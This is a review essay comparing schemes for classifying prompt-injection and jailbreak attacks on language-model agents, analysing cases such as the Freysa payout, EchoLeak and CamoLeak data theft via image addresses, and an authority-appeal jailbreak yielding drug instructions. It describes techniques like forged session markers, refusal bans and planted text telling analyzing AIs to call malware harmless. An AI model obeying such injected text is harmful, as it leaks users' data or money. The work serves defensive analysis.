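| Governance | Logs and accountability | Harm that nobody can trace |

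Harms are also sorted into four time classes. In T1, the harm occurs within a single call to the model, and in T2, within the same session. In T3, the attacker's text enters the agent's memory in one session and does harm in a later one, so neither session's log contains the whole attack. T4 covers harm not tied to sessions. The agent's behavior may drift gradually without any attack text, or something planted during training may stay inactive until triggered.

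Together these make a grid of 28 cells. Chu sorted 116 papers into it, some into more than one cell, for a total of 144 placements. Only nine placements (6.3 percent) fell in the cells that combine the last three layers with T3 or T4, and none of the benchmarks in the survey tested T3 or T4 attacks. This part of the work is useful whatever one thinks of OWASP's labels, because a company that reviews its logs one session at a time could miss a T3 attack.

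Freysa is easy to place in the grid as a T1 attack on tool execution, because a user's message led to the misuse of a tool in one exchange. EchoLeak is harder to place. The email reached the model through a search, which suggests tool execution. But an email waiting in a mailbox also meets Chu's test for the memory layer, which is whether something is written at one time and takes effect when the system reads it later. The time class depends on whether the attack is timed from when the email arrives or from when Copilot retrieves it.

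The authority appeal could also fit in either of two layers. Chu lists jailbreaks under the foundation layer but treats a false premise in the model's reasoning as an attack on the cognitive layer. Either way, the scientist's version and the stranger's version would fall in the same layer.

To show that OWASP's labels misdirect defenders, Chu compares the defenses suggested by the label and by the layer for five attacks.

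| Attack | OWASP label (2023 list) | Defense the label suggests | Layer | Defense the layer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email tool that secretly copied messages to an attacker | Insecure plugin design | Audit packages, validate tool formats | Ecosystem | Check the tool against an approved inventory |
| Project files that made GitHub Copilot run code | Insecure plugin design | Audit and sign packages | Tool execution | Isolate tool output, mark files as untrusted |
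| Poisoned documents in a knowledge base | Training data poisoning | Validate data on entry | Memory | Track the origin of each memory entry |
| A jailbreak that spreads between agents | Prompt injection | Safety training and filters for each agent | Coordination | Authenticate agents, use different models |
| An optimized string of characters | Prompt injection | Filter out improbable text | Foundation | Train the model on such strings |

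The two prompt injections illustrate the argument well, since authenticating agents does not protect against a string that a user types into a chat window. But the table supports the argument less than its caption does. The caption gives the last three attacks the same OWASP label, while the table lists the poisoned documents under training data poisoning, so only two pairs of attacks share a label.

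Grouping the Copilot attack with the email tool under "insecure plugin design" is also questionable. That category comes from OWASP's 2023 list and is not in the current one. Where OWASP's documents didn't mention an attack, Chu chose the closest fit, and another analyst might have chosen differently. Damianakis and Psounis, for example, treat what appears to be the same Copilot attack as a prompt injection. With that label, it would no longer share a category with the email tool.

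Some of the defenses in the third column, such as a text filter for prompt injection, are weaker than what OWASP now recommends. Its 2026 advice on prompt injection is to assume that the model will eventually fail, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. Chu prefers a similar defense for the Copilot attack.

The last row also has a factual problem. Chu says that attackers build optimized strings to have low perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, and that a filter for improbable text will therefore miss them. But these strings often look like gibberish, which such a filter should catch, and Damianakis and Psounis list perplexity filters among the defenses against them. An attacker can search for strings that read more naturally, but then the right defense depends on the kind of string, and both kinds fall in the same layer.

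Chu supports the argument with a theorem, according to which a defense at one layer has no power to detect an attack at another. Let Xᵢ be everything that is visible at layer i. A "pure" defense at that layer bases its alarm on Xᵢ alone, so the alarm is some function f(Xᵢ). A "localized" attack at layer j changes Xⱼ and leaves the distribution of everything at the other layers as it was. For any two different layers, it follows that

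P(f(Xᵢ) = alarm | attack) = P(f(Xᵢ) = alarm | no attack).

If a filter raises a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary traffic, it will also flag, by chance, 1 percent of the attacks that leave no trace in the data it observes. This follows almost directly from the definitions.

The main practical question is whether real attacks stay in one layer, and EchoLeak did not. Its text started in a mailbox, entered the context window and then shaped a web address that Copilot wrote. Microsoft's classifier and link filter each had access to part of the attack but did not detect it.

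An attack that makes an agent misuse a tool has to change the calls the tool receives, so a check on those calls can stop the attack even if it began at another layer. A spending limit would have protected Freysa's money whether we count the winning message as an attack on the model's training, its reasoning or its tools.

Chu acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply to attacks that span layers, or to defenses that observe more than one layer. The survey also describes dangerous attacks as often crossing layers, so the theorem excludes many of the cases that would most worry a defender. The theorem is still a good reason not to rely on an audit of an agent's memory to find a backdoor introduced in training. But it doesn't establish that OWASP's labels lead to the wrong defense, because that depends on the advice that comes with each label.

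### Whether two analysts would choose the same label

The Copilot attack shows that careful people can label the same incident differently. Measuring how often this happens requires giving the same cases to several analysts and correcting their rate of agreement for chance, as Cohen's kappa does.

In the earlier example, 80 percent agreement gave a kappa of only 0.38, because both analysts called most attacks prompt injections. Suppose instead that each uses two labels equally often. Chance alone would then produce agreement on 50 percent of cases, and the same 80 percent would give

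κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

These analysts have covered 60 percent of the distance between luck and perfect agreement.

Chu coded all 116 papers alone and didn't measure agreement between coders. As a partial check, Chu recoded the eight papers with the least certain placements the other way, and the count in the neglected part of the grid changed by at most two. This makes the main finding more credible, but a second coder might have doubted the placement of different papers.

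Damianakis and Psounis did measure agreement, though mostly between a person and a machine. A language model labeled thousands of attacks with their taxonomy, and the first author labeled 300 of the same attacks without seeing the model's answers. Since an attack can have several labels, they used a measure called micro-F1,

F1 = 2M / (A + B),

where A and B are the numbers of labels that the two sides assigned and M is the number they had in common. The result was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the finer techniques, where 1 means identical labels. Two runs of the model agreed with each other slightly better, at 0.99 and 0.97.

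These scores are high, but micro-F1 does not correct for chance. One of the six classes, manipulation of the instruction itself, applies to 99 percent of the benchmark attacks in the collection, and these attacks belong to an average of 1.91 classes each. Giving every attack only that label would therefore score 2 × 0.99 / (1 + 1.91), or about 0.68.

When a label fits nearly every attack, two analysts can agree on it often by chance alone, and kappa corrects for this. If each analyst applied the label to 99 percent of attacks and they agreed on 98 percent, chance agreement would also be about 98 percent, and kappa would be roughly zero. Reporting kappa separately for each class would help, because the nearly universal class then couldn't make the others look more reliable than they are.

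The comparison also had only one human annotator, who had helped write the definitions. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that it therefore can't show how well two people would agree. An analyst at another company would have only the published rules and might find borderline cases harder.

The choice of test cases also affects whether agreement between analysts can be measured. If two analysts call every attack "prompt injection", observed and chance agreement are both 100 percent, so kappa is undefined (0/0). A useful test of OWASP's or MITRE's labels would need attacks from many categories, including attacks that are hard to classify, such as EchoLeak. It should also let analysts assign several labels, because some apparent disagreement may come from making them choose one.

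## Taxonomies built on how the attack text works

Most schemes for classifying AI attacks mix together how an attack text gets the model to comply, how it reaches the model and what it is for. PIAtlas, the taxonomy behind the 44-scheme crosswalk by Damianakis and Psounis, classifies attacks only by how the attacker builds the text.

Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) had taken a similar approach in *Attack Atlas*, sorting single-message attacks by the prompt alone, partly because different attacks need different filters. They noted that elaborate role-play is often easy for a classifier to spot, while an application that accepts only short English sentences may not need a defense against encoded text. PIAtlas also covers agents, and its classes come from an explicit account of what a model does with an instruction.

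### Six decisions and six classes

Damianakis and Psounis hold the attacker's request fixed, such as getting an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address, and ask what else in the text the attacker could change. They describe six decisions that a model makes before acting on an instruction. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and changing that part gives one class of attack.

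| The model's decision | Class | Example | Defense aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text | Obfuscation | The attacker encodes the request | Decode text before checking it |
| Work out where it came from | Structural spoofing | The attacker formats it as a system message | Separate trusted text from untrusted text |
| Recognize an instruction and rank it | Instruction manipulation | The attacker cancels earlier instructions | Train the model to rank instructions |
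| Weigh the reasons for complying | Social engineering | The attacker claims to be an administrator | Verify the claim outside the conversation |
| Judge the request in its situation | Scenario framing | The attacker tells the model it has no rules | Limit the roles a model will adopt |
| Choose the form of the response | Output coercion | The attacker demands a reply that opens with agreement | Check the output |

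The six classes contain 34 techniques and 131 narrower forms. Analysts label stretches of text, so one message can belong to several classes. Even a bare command counts as instruction manipulation, so that class appears in nearly every attack and isn't very informative by itself.

Classes derived this way are easier to challenge than a list of known tricks, because a critic can look for a seventh decision. Damianakis and Psounis also require that any new class work through a new mechanism, not fit inside an existing class, appear in at least three independent sources, and have its own kind of defense.

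But nobody has observed these six decisions inside a model. Damianakis and Psounis present them as a simplified account of behavior, and say they would merge two classes if models turned out to make the two corresponding decisions at once. They accept that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense.

Experiments on defenses could help settle where to draw the boundaries between classes. For example, SEA's safety instruction worked far better against social pressure than against overt commands, which supports classifying social engineering separately from instruction manipulation. PIAtlas names a defense for each class but doesn't report testing whether each defense works better against its own class than against the other five.

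### Rules for near neighbors

When a passage could fit two classes, analysts ask which part of the text the words change.

| Similar content | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| A claim of authority | In prose: social engineering | In a fake tag or tool result: structural spoofing |
| A role | A person claims it: social engineering | The attacker gives it to the model: scenario framing |
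| Refusal | The text argues against it: social engineering | The text forbids it: output coercion |
| The assistant's own words | The text invents past ones: structural spoofing | The text dictates the next ones: output coercion |
| Pressure | A real-world deadline: social engineering | A label marking the instruction as important: instruction manipulation |
| A purpose | A real one: social engineering | One in a fictional world: scenario framing |

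Analysts decode any hidden text first and consider instruction manipulation last. Hiding text only from human readers, for example in a comment in a web page's code, counts as delivery because the model still receives ordinary words.

These rules separate Freysa's winner from the losing players who posed as auditors, which the ATLAS labels could not do. Posing as an auditor is social engineering. The winner declared a fresh session and gave the payment function a new meaning, both of which PIAtlas lists as forms of instruction manipulation. The winner also banned refusals, which is output coercion, and offered $100, which is social engineering. The claim of administrator access is harder to classify. It would be social engineering if written in plain prose, structural spoofing if laid out like a system notice, and scenario framing if it meant that the agent itself had entered a special mode.

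The authority appeal falls outside PIAtlas because Damianakis and Psounis exclude pure jailbreaks, in which there are no instructions from an application or another user to override. An analyst who applied the classes anyway could not tell the attack from its control, because both versions would count as scenario framing. The scientist and the stranger both belong to an imagined scene, and social engineering requires a claim about the sender or the real world.

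The 2025 prompt about a famous AI developer's promise makes such a claim. Its control prompt, in which the promise comes from someone ignorant of AI, would probably get the same label, because a prompt only has to name whoever gave permission to qualify. PIAtlas identifies the kind of appeal but not its strength.

### The corpus and the labels

To test the scheme, Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets and removed exact duplicates, which left 444,498 attack instructions. About half come from Gandalf and Mosscap, two public challenges by the security company Lakera. Some competition entries aren't attacks, and in the two competitions with published results, about 2 percent of entries achieved their goal.

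The main findings rest on a much smaller set of 8,663 labeled records. The 4,663 that Damianakis and Psounis call curated are the attack templates from thirteen benchmarks. The other 4,000 are a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack a simulated email assistant that had working defenses. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels and quoted the words that justified each one.

An appendix supplements the combined score of 0.97 with a separate Cohen's kappa for each class, calculated on the 300 records that the first author also labeled.

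| Class | Records labeled by the model | Records labeled by the author | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 293 | 294 | 99.7% | 0.92 |
| Structural spoofing | 169 | 167 | 98.7% | 0.97 |
| Obfuscation | 110 | 100 | 95.3% | 0.90 |
| Social engineering | 142 | 131 | 95.7% | 0.91 |
| Scenario framing | 46 | 45 | 99.0% | 0.96 |
| Output coercion | 40 | 39 | 97.7% | 0.90 |

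These high values show that agreement was good even outside the nearly universal class. The figure for instruction manipulation is fragile, though. The model and the author disagreed on one record, and two more disagreements would have lowered kappa to about 0.76. They distinguished consistently between authority in prose and authority in forged formatting, and never chose different labels from that pair for the same record.

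Finer labels are less reliable. The model and the author chose exactly the same classes for 87.3 percent of the records, but exactly the same techniques for only 56 percent.

Damianakis and Psounis also looked for the classes without using labels. They used an embedding model to turn each curated template into a list of numbers, then used an algorithm to group similar templates. When they instructed the model to represent rhetorical strategy, the groups matched the labels with a score of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Without that instruction, the score was 0.36.

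That is weaker independent support than it appears, because sorting the templates by benchmark alone already scores 0.40. Pairs of templates that used identical techniques but came from different benchmarks landed in the same group only 0.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent for random pairs. So the groups depend heavily on the style in which each benchmark's templates are written.

### Curated tests and live defenses

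The competition entries differ a good deal from the curated templates. A single agent benchmark, ASB, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 curated templates, which complicates the comparison. ASB combines 400 tool names with five standard wrappers, and essentially none of the resulting templates hides its text or gives a social reason. The middle column shows the published figures with ASB subtracted.

| Class | Curated | Curated without ASB | Live defense |
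|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who adapt to a defense favor the classes that benchmarks neglect. The evidence for this is good for forged sources and obscured text, with or without ASB, but for social reasons, more than half of the gap comes from ASB. The competition figure of 67 percent is also a little high, because the model labeled attacks as social engineering slightly too often. Correcting for its errors lowers the figure to 59 percent.

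These percentages count attempts, most of which failed. The sample also isn't typical of the whole competition. It comes from roughly the first half of the first phase's entries, a portion that includes every entry that got the assistant to call its email function. Attackers who see a filter block plain text have an obvious reason to disguise their text, so the 69 percent may partly reflect the filters this competition used.

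The comparison still shows a problem with how researchers test defenses. Among widely used agent benchmarks, AgentDojo contains four of the six classes and InjecAgent contains two. Neither includes scenario framing, in which the attack text invents a false situation, so a company whose agent does well on both has little evidence about how the agent would handle such attacks.

### Thirteen real products

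Damianakis and Psounis also labeled thirteen attacks on real products that security researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026. None needed more than three classes. Instruction manipulation appeared in all thirteen, structural spoofing in five, and social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion in two each. Obfuscation appeared in one. (Documented variants would add one case each to spoofing and obfuscation.)

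In their basic form, four of the attacks used only instruction manipulation. The clever part was often how the attacker got the text in or the data out. An attack on Perplexity's Comet browser hid a plain instruction behind a Reddit spoiler tag. CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, sent out stolen text one character at a time through image addresses.

Social reasons appeared in two of these thirteen attacks but in most of the competition entries. One likely explanation is that many of the products followed plain instructions, so the researchers didn't need to persuade them. Thirteen cases are too few to show that persuasion rarely matters in practice, and nearly all of them involve assistants connected to tools. An attacker who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot has to get past the model's refusals.

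PIAtlas therefore leaves out much of what made these attacks succeed. The omission is deliberate and keeps the classes distinct, but a defender with only the PIAtlas labels for CamoLeak wouldn't know to check image addresses.

### McHugh's seven components

The component model that McHugh published in August 2026 includes delivery and goals. It starts from a complaint about record-keeping. An exploit developer can name the parts of a buffer overflow, but analysts usually record a prompt injection as one long string of text. McHugh divides it into seven parts, all but two of which (the delivery vector and the return channel) belong to the text itself:

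- the carrier, or harmless-looking content around the instruction, such as a bug report
- the delivery vector, which is direct or indirect
- concealment from people or filters
- the context-break, which makes the earlier instructions seem finished
- privilege escalation
- the payload, or what the attacker wants done
- the return channel, which takes the results back to the attacker

An attack can lack several of these. McHugh also records separately whether the text persists, for instance in an agent's memory.

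McHugh names two types of privilege escalation, alignment bypass (getting past a refusal or a system prompt's limits) and capability abuse (misusing access the agent already has). An attack can involve either, both or neither. The authority appeal is purely alignment bypass. Freysa seems to involve both, since the winner got around an explicit rule and then used the agent's own payment tool. The distinction is useful to defenders because tighter permissions limit capability abuse but don't stop the model from giving a forbidden answer.

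McHugh describes an authorized test on a group of agents that managed customer accounts. The attack text posed as an internal diagnostic task and got an agent to look up a customer number that contained a classic SQL injection. A filter that reads only the chat would miss the injection, and a database scanner would miss the false story, so a defender who records both parts can see where each check belongs.

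McHugh wants labels to follow the attacker's objective, while Damianakis and Psounis deliberately ignore it in PIAtlas. For example, a malware sample from June 2025 contained text telling any AI that analyzed the file to report it as harmless, though this failed on the models that the security company Check Point tried. McHugh classifies the text as an attempt to subvert a security system, with no return channel. PIAtlas classifies the text's order to ignore earlier instructions as instruction manipulation, the same class as an order to forward someone's email.

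### EchoLeak in both schemes

Both papers analyze EchoLeak, and their labels overlap surprisingly little.

| Part of the attack | PIAtlas | McHugh's components |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email that Copilot retrieves | Delivery, left out | Indirect delivery by email and retrieval |
| The email stays in the mailbox | Left out | Persistence |
| Instructions worded for the employee | Instruction manipulation | No clear entry, perhaps concealment |
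| A compliance reason for not citing the email | Social engineering | No entry |
| Copilot's access to company data | Left out | Capability abuse |
| Picking out secrets | Goal, left out | Payload |
| An image address that carries the data out | Delivery, left out | Return channel |

PIAtlas explains how the email's wording got it past the classifier and kept it out of the citations. The component model covers the route in, the access and the route out, the three places where Microsoft could have set the firmest limits. An analyst with only one of these records would miss about half of the attack.

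The PIAtlas labels can also mislead. In EchoLeak, the compliance reason applied only to hiding the email, and Copilot needed no social reason to collect the secrets. Listing EchoLeak under "social engineering" without further detail would wrongly suggest that persuasion drove the theft.

The papers differ on one substantive point. McHugh lists "structural separators" among the parts of the email, but Damianakis and Psounis find no structural spoofing in it. Both may be right, because headings can divide an email into sections without falsely appearing to come from a trusted source, which PIAtlas requires for structural spoofing. Anyone combining the papers' records would have to notice why the descriptions differ.

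McHugh gives written rules for such choices but reports no study of analysts applying them. One phrase can fill several roles, and a switch of language, for example, often counts as both concealment and a context-break. McHugh also expects analysts to disagree about where one objective ends and the next begins. PIAtlas did measure agreement, though only between one author and a model.

The component model is also weak on persuasion. It lists emotional and social manipulation only as examples of alignment bypass and has no field for the type of manipulation, so a false claim of authority and a false deadline would be recorded the same way.

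### The same sentence in another task

Schemes that classify only the attack text also have difficulty because the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate instruction, depending on the user's task. Suppose a document tells its reader to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarize the document should not send the report, but an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions should. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) use this example in *The Devil is in the Context* to argue that analysts should classify the injected text together with the user's task and the system around it.

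The taxonomy has nine yes-or-no dimensions. Three depend mainly on the attack text: whether the attacker splits it across several inputs, whether a person could understand it without decoding, and whether it waits for a condition. Three compare the text with the user's task: whether it concerns the same topic, whether it changes the agent's actions or only their content, and whether it lets the task finish. The last three depend on the system: whether the system trusts the text's source, whether the user can see the text, and whether the attack changes the agent's memory or settings.

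The dimension on finishing the task separates attacks that call for different checks. One attack might make an agent send a report to the attacker instead of the user's supervisor, while another might make it send the report to both. A check that the supervisor received the report would catch only the first. PIAtlas could give both attacks the same label because their text may use the same technique.

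Chang and colleagues found that 13 percent of the possible pairings of categories from different dimensions were missing from all nine benchmarks they examined. They also altered 40 AgentDojo cases to fill selected gaps, and some of the new versions succeeded where the originals had failed.

None of the scheme's nine dimensions covers the reason an attacker gives the model for complying. The scheme also excludes direct instructions from users, so it does not cover Freysa or the authority appeal. It is more a complement to PIAtlas than a competitor.

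### Belief, intention and permission

Context can also help a system decide whether to allow an action when an agent attempts it. In *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) trace attacks through three stages. The agent forms a belief from what it reads, turns that belief into an intention, and then needs permission to carry it out. They argue that attacks succeed because permissions stay fixed while the agent's trustworthiness changes with its input. For example, an agent allowed to read email can use the same permission to summarize a meeting or to collect password-reset links.

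They propose comparing trust with risk before each action:

S = (T_B × T_I) / R.

T_B is trust in the agent's beliefs, based on their source, the model's certainty and the consistency of its answers. T_I is trust in the planned action, based on the tool and what it may return. R is the highest of three risk scores, which cover the secrecy of the data, how hard the action is to undo, and how far the damage could spread. The system takes the action if S is high, asks the user if S is moderate, and blocks the action if S is low.

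Shi and colleagues give the example of hidden text in a web advertisement that instructs a phone agent to transfer money. They set T_B at 0.09, T_I at 0.3 and R at 1, so S is 0.027, far below their threshold of 1.5.

However, none of the trust scores in their examples exceeds 1. If 1 is the maximum, S can't exceed 1 when R is 1, so even a transfer that the user wanted would fall below 1.5. The same problem affects their other example, in which a phone agent tapped so fast while trying to buy tickets that online services froze users' accounts. With a risk of 0.9, even perfect trust gives only 1.11, which is below the threshold of 1.2. A company could choose lower thresholds, but Shi and colleagues assigned the scores by hand and offer no data for setting the thresholds. They describe the framework as a way to organize existing research, which is a more reasonable use for it.

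The framework describes EchoLeak well, because an outsider's email deserved little trust and the data was confidential. It describes Freysa less well, because it gives the highest trust to instructions from authenticated users, and the winner was a user. Under it, only the size and finality of the payout would have counted against the transfer.

Persuasion fits this taxonomy worst. Shi and colleagues place Zeng's study of persuasive jailbreaks under consistency, which they would measure by checking whether the model contradicts itself across several attempts. But a persuasive message can produce the same wrong answer every time. The agent in Boots's experiment gave in to the appeal to its earlier agreement almost every time, so it would have scored as highly stable on a consistency check.

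## What an adequate classification would record

No scheme so far records everything a defender would want to know about an attack on a language model. Researchers who classified ordinary computer break-ins in the 1990s had similar trouble, because real attacks combined methods and didn't fit into one category. They classified the parts of each attack separately instead, which also works for attacks written in ordinary language.

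### The classic criteria

In the 1990s, incident response teams collected reports that nobody could combine, because each team used its own terms. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, proposed a shared vocabulary, which they refined using incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. (This is John Howard, not the author of InjectLab.)

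Howard and Longstaff wanted categories to be exclusive, so that an attack fits only one, and exhaustive, so that every attack fits somewhere. They also wanted categories to be useful, widely accepted, unambiguous and repeatable, so that different people classify an attack the same way. They expected any real taxonomy to fall short on some of these criteria.

Exclusivity, the requirement that categories not overlap, causes the most trouble. A virus can contain a logic bomb, code that waits for some condition before doing damage, so one program can fit both categories. Sorting attacks by result into corruption, leakage and denial of service avoids most overlaps, but Howard and Longstaff thought so few categories gave little insight.

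Howard and Longstaff divided an incident into seven parts: attacker, tool, vulnerability, action, target, unauthorized result and objective. An analyst chooses from a short list for each part, but some choices overlap, since a toolkit contains scripts. Howard and Longstaff told analysts to record only the most sophisticated tool, which made the categories exclusive but discarded information.

Freysa's winning message shows why a similar rule would be a mistake here. It redefined a function, banned refusals and offered money, and a defender would want to know about all three. Damianakis and Psounis get around this by labeling the shortest stretch of text that does one thing. They compare this to the periodic table, where each element has one place but a molecule can contain several elements. (They make an exception for disguised text, because the disguised words may also be doing something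 else.)

Separate fields also keep the number of labels manageable. Six fields with five possible values each need 30 labels, while a list that gives each whole attack exactly one label could need 5⁶, or 15,625.

Each field needs the values "other" and "unknown" to be exhaustive. Analysts shouldn't mix them up, because many "other" entries would suggest that the list needs a new value, while many "unknown" entries would suggest that investigators need better logs.

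Even when scoring rules are clear, two organizations can score the same vulnerability differently. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 under CVSS 3.1, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. They agreed that the attacker needed no account and no action from the victim, so they must have disagreed about something else, such as how far the damage could spread.

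Some later schemes explicitly allow classes to overlap. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, written for response teams, warns that one incident may belong to several classes.

### Eight fields

A record would start with what incident reports usually contain, such as the date, the product and, if known, the attacker. Eight more fields would describe the attack. Each is needed because without it, two different attacks could look the same.

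*Authority overridden.* Developers rank the sources a model should obey. In Damianakis and Psounis's summary of several companies' documents, the model developer's safety rules come first, followed by instructions from the platform, the application builder and the user, in that order. Retrieved documents and tool results have no authority. ATLAS gives Freysa and the authority appeal the same two labels, direct prompt injection and jailbreak, for how they worked. But the Freysa player overrode the game's operator, who could have added a spending limit, while the authority appeal overrides safety training, which only the model's developer can change.

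An adequate classification would record how an attack was delivered. An attack on the Comet browser used a plain instruction in a Reddit post, and one on GitHub Copilot used a plain instruction in a source-code comment, so defenders would have to screen different text in each case.

*Construction.* SEA's purely social attacks and those with overt commands need separate labels because they require different defenses. This field could use PIAtlas's six classes and quote the words that justify each label. It also needs a line of plain description, because the classes can't distinguish the scientist case from the stranger case.

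An adequate classification would record which powers an attack misused. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both began with an email and sent private data to an outside address. But ShadowLeak didn't use the victim's browser, so a stricter image policy in the browser would not have helped.

An adequate classification would record the attack's effect on the target. *Classifying Cyber Events* (2019) describes this as the key question for assessing risk, but reports that only two earlier taxonomies had proposed their own categories for it. One was Howard's, whose five results, such as disclosure of information and denial of service, leave no obvious place for a mistaken payment or a harmful answer. The classification would also record the size of the effect, since two kinds of attack in SEA both succeeded but stole very different sums. Analysts should determine the effect from logs, as SEA's researchers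 did.

An adequate classification would record how long an attack lasts. EchoLeak and SpAIware both sent data out through image addresses, but deleting the email would have ended EchoLeak, while SpAIware continued until someone cleared the assistant's memory. Chu's four time classes are a good start. Recording when the attacker's text arrived, when it first took effect and when it stopped working would also settle how to classify an email that sits in a mailbox before taking effect.

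An adequate classification would record each attack's success rate, the model version and the number of tries. Freysa's winning message and the authority appeal both succeeded, but the evidence for them differs greatly. One success in one try is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2.5 to 100 percent, using a standard 95 percent interval. The authority appeal succeeded in 35 percent of 9,000 runs, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The classification would also record the success rate without the trick, which was 25 percent in the authority-appeal experiment.

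An adequate classification would record which control would have stopped the attack. Reddy and Gujral describe a simpler version of EchoLeak in which the employee had to click a link. Closing the loophole in the image policy would have stopped the zero-click attack but not the simpler one. A link filter that recognized the missed format would probably have stopped both.

This last field is the hardest to fill in. Howard and Longstaff found that response teams rarely learned what a victim did to fix the problem, because they were mostly involved early on. Naming a control that would have worked is harder still, so the record should show whether anyone reran the attack with the control in place or only inferred that it would help.

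An attack spread over several messages needs several linked records, as McHugh suggests, and a record of the total harm. Otherwise the request for $50 for parking would again look harmless.

### The three cases

The last column shows which existing schemes could supply at least part of each field.

| Field | Freysa | EchoLeak | Authority appeal | Existing source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority overridden | The game's operator | Microsoft and the employee | The models' developers | Developers' rankings of instructions |
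| Delivery | Direct, in a paid message | Indirect, in an email that Copilot retrieved | Direct, in a chat message | ATLAS, McHugh |
| Construction | Forged session markers, a redefined function, a ban on refusals, an offer of money | Instructions worded for the employee, a compliance reason for hiding the email | A fictional scene in which a famous scientist asks | PIAtlas, but not for the difference between scientist and stranger |
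| Powers misused | The payment tool | Access to company data, display of images | None beyond answering | ATLAS, McHugh |
| Effect | $47,316.05 paid out | Data theft in a demonstration, no known loss to customers | Full or partial drug instructions | ATLAS, CVE for data theft, F3 for payments |
| Duration | One exchange | From the email's arrival until its deletion or a fix | One exchange | Chu |
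| Success rate | One success in one try, model version unknown | Rate and model version unknown | 35% of 9,000 runs, against 25% for the control, on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash | None in regular use |
| Control | A spending limit or human approval, untested | Microsoft's fix, or keeping outside email away from company files (untested) | Perhaps a filter on answers, untested | ATLAS, NIST's list of security controls |

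Willison's fuller copy of the Freysa log helps fill in the construction field. The message opened with markers that seemed to close one session and start another, followed by a tag for an administrator's terminal. This formatting made the claim of administrator access look like part of the system, so it counts as structural spoofing in PIAtlas.

The success rate of attacks on Freysa is hard to determine from the game's statistics. The 482 messages used many different tricks, so one success in 482 isn't the success rate of any one trick. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, also reports that earlier players' messages influenced the agent, so the winning message might have done better or worse against a fresh copy of the agent.

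EchoLeak's success rate is unknown, and outsiders can no longer measure it because Microsoft has changed the product. McHugh recommends recording an expected range of success rates instead of a yes or no, but gives no rates for the four cases in the paper's main comparison.

EchoLeak has the opposite problem, with too many candidates for the control field. Reddy and Gujral match each step of the attack to a defense that failed and to controls from NIST's catalog. They match the step where Copilot retrieved the email to least privilege, and the outgoing link to a limit on where information may flow. An analyst should list all of these controls and ideally mark the earliest one that would have stopped the attack by itself.

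### Harm without an attacker

Howard and Longstaff define an attack as a series of intentional steps toward a result the system's owner hasn't approved. By that definition, even the Freysa case may not count as an attack, because the agent's instructions forbade the payout but the rules of the game allowed it.

The definition also excludes accidents, yet an agent can cause similar harm without anyone manipulating it. It might pay the same invoice twice, or put a confidential figure in an email because it seemed relevant. Chu's fourth time class already allows for harm without any attack text.

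One practical reason to record attacks and agent mistakes in the same database is that when money goes missing, an investigator may not know for weeks whether someone planted an instruction. If the form requires the investigator to name an attacker, they have to guess or leave the incident out, and either choice distorts the statistics. Some controls also apply to both, since a spending limit limits losses whether someone fooled the agent or it made a mistake.

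However, treating accidents as attacks would make the attack categories less useful. An accidental double payment has no attack construction to label. Filters for persuasive text would not prevent it, so counting it as an attack would make those filters look less effective than they are.

Howard and Longstaff distinguish an attack from an event, which is an action directed at a target, whether or not anyone authorized it. A database built on this distinction could record the powers misused, effect, duration and control for every harmful event. Analysts would fill in the fields for delivery and construction only if they found text that had influenced the agent. The attacker field could then be empty, but the database would have to distinguish "none found" from "not yet investigated".

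A third value would cover text written without harmful intent that an agent wrongly obeyed, such as an instruction in a document it only had to summarize. These cases have a delivery route and an instruction but no attacker, so they belong in the incident database and in tests of defenses, but not in counts of attacks.

### Extending, linking or replacing ATLAS

MITRE could add the missing fields to ATLAS itself. Security teams would keep their existing codes and tools, and incident reports would still use one vocabulary. Numbering the jailbreak strategies would be fairly easy. But a success rate or a duration describes a particular attack on a particular product rather than a general technique, so it would fit better in ATLAS's case studies. Developers would then have to disclose model versions and failure rates, which some might resist. Older case studies would have gaps until someone filled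 them in.

Replacing ATLAS would allow a cleaner design but take far more work. Security teams would have to rewrite detection rules and retrain analysts, developers would have to relabel their test results, and anyone counting incidents couldn't directly compare counts from before and after the change. A replacement would also have to rebuild the parts of ATLAS that already work. For example, ATLAS describes EchoLeak's image trick well, and a scheme made only for persuasion wouldn't cover it.

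The third option, which McHugh proposes, is to keep ATLAS and link a separate behavioral record to it. The record would use ATLAS codes for techniques and CVE numbers for known flaws. Organizations would exchange it in STIX, a standard format for threat information. Teams that didn't need the extra fields could ignore them. But McHugh lists the necessary STIX extension as future work, so it isn't available yet.

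Linking also takes ongoing work, because analysts must learn two schemes and someone has to update the crosswalk whenever either one changes. ATLAS points to an old ATT&CK number, which shows how easily an update can be missed. Developers would have to supply the same test results as they would for an extended ATLAS, though they could share sensitive details with fewer people.

People reporting incidents may leave a long form unfinished. Trusted Introducer advises organizations to exchange only its main categories, because subcategories cause confusion between organizations, and it questions whether finer labels are worth the effort even internally. A sensible compromise would be to share four fields at first (delivery, powers misused, effect and duration) and keep the rest in the team's own files. The construction labels matter most to people who test models, many of whom already work with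 the attack text.

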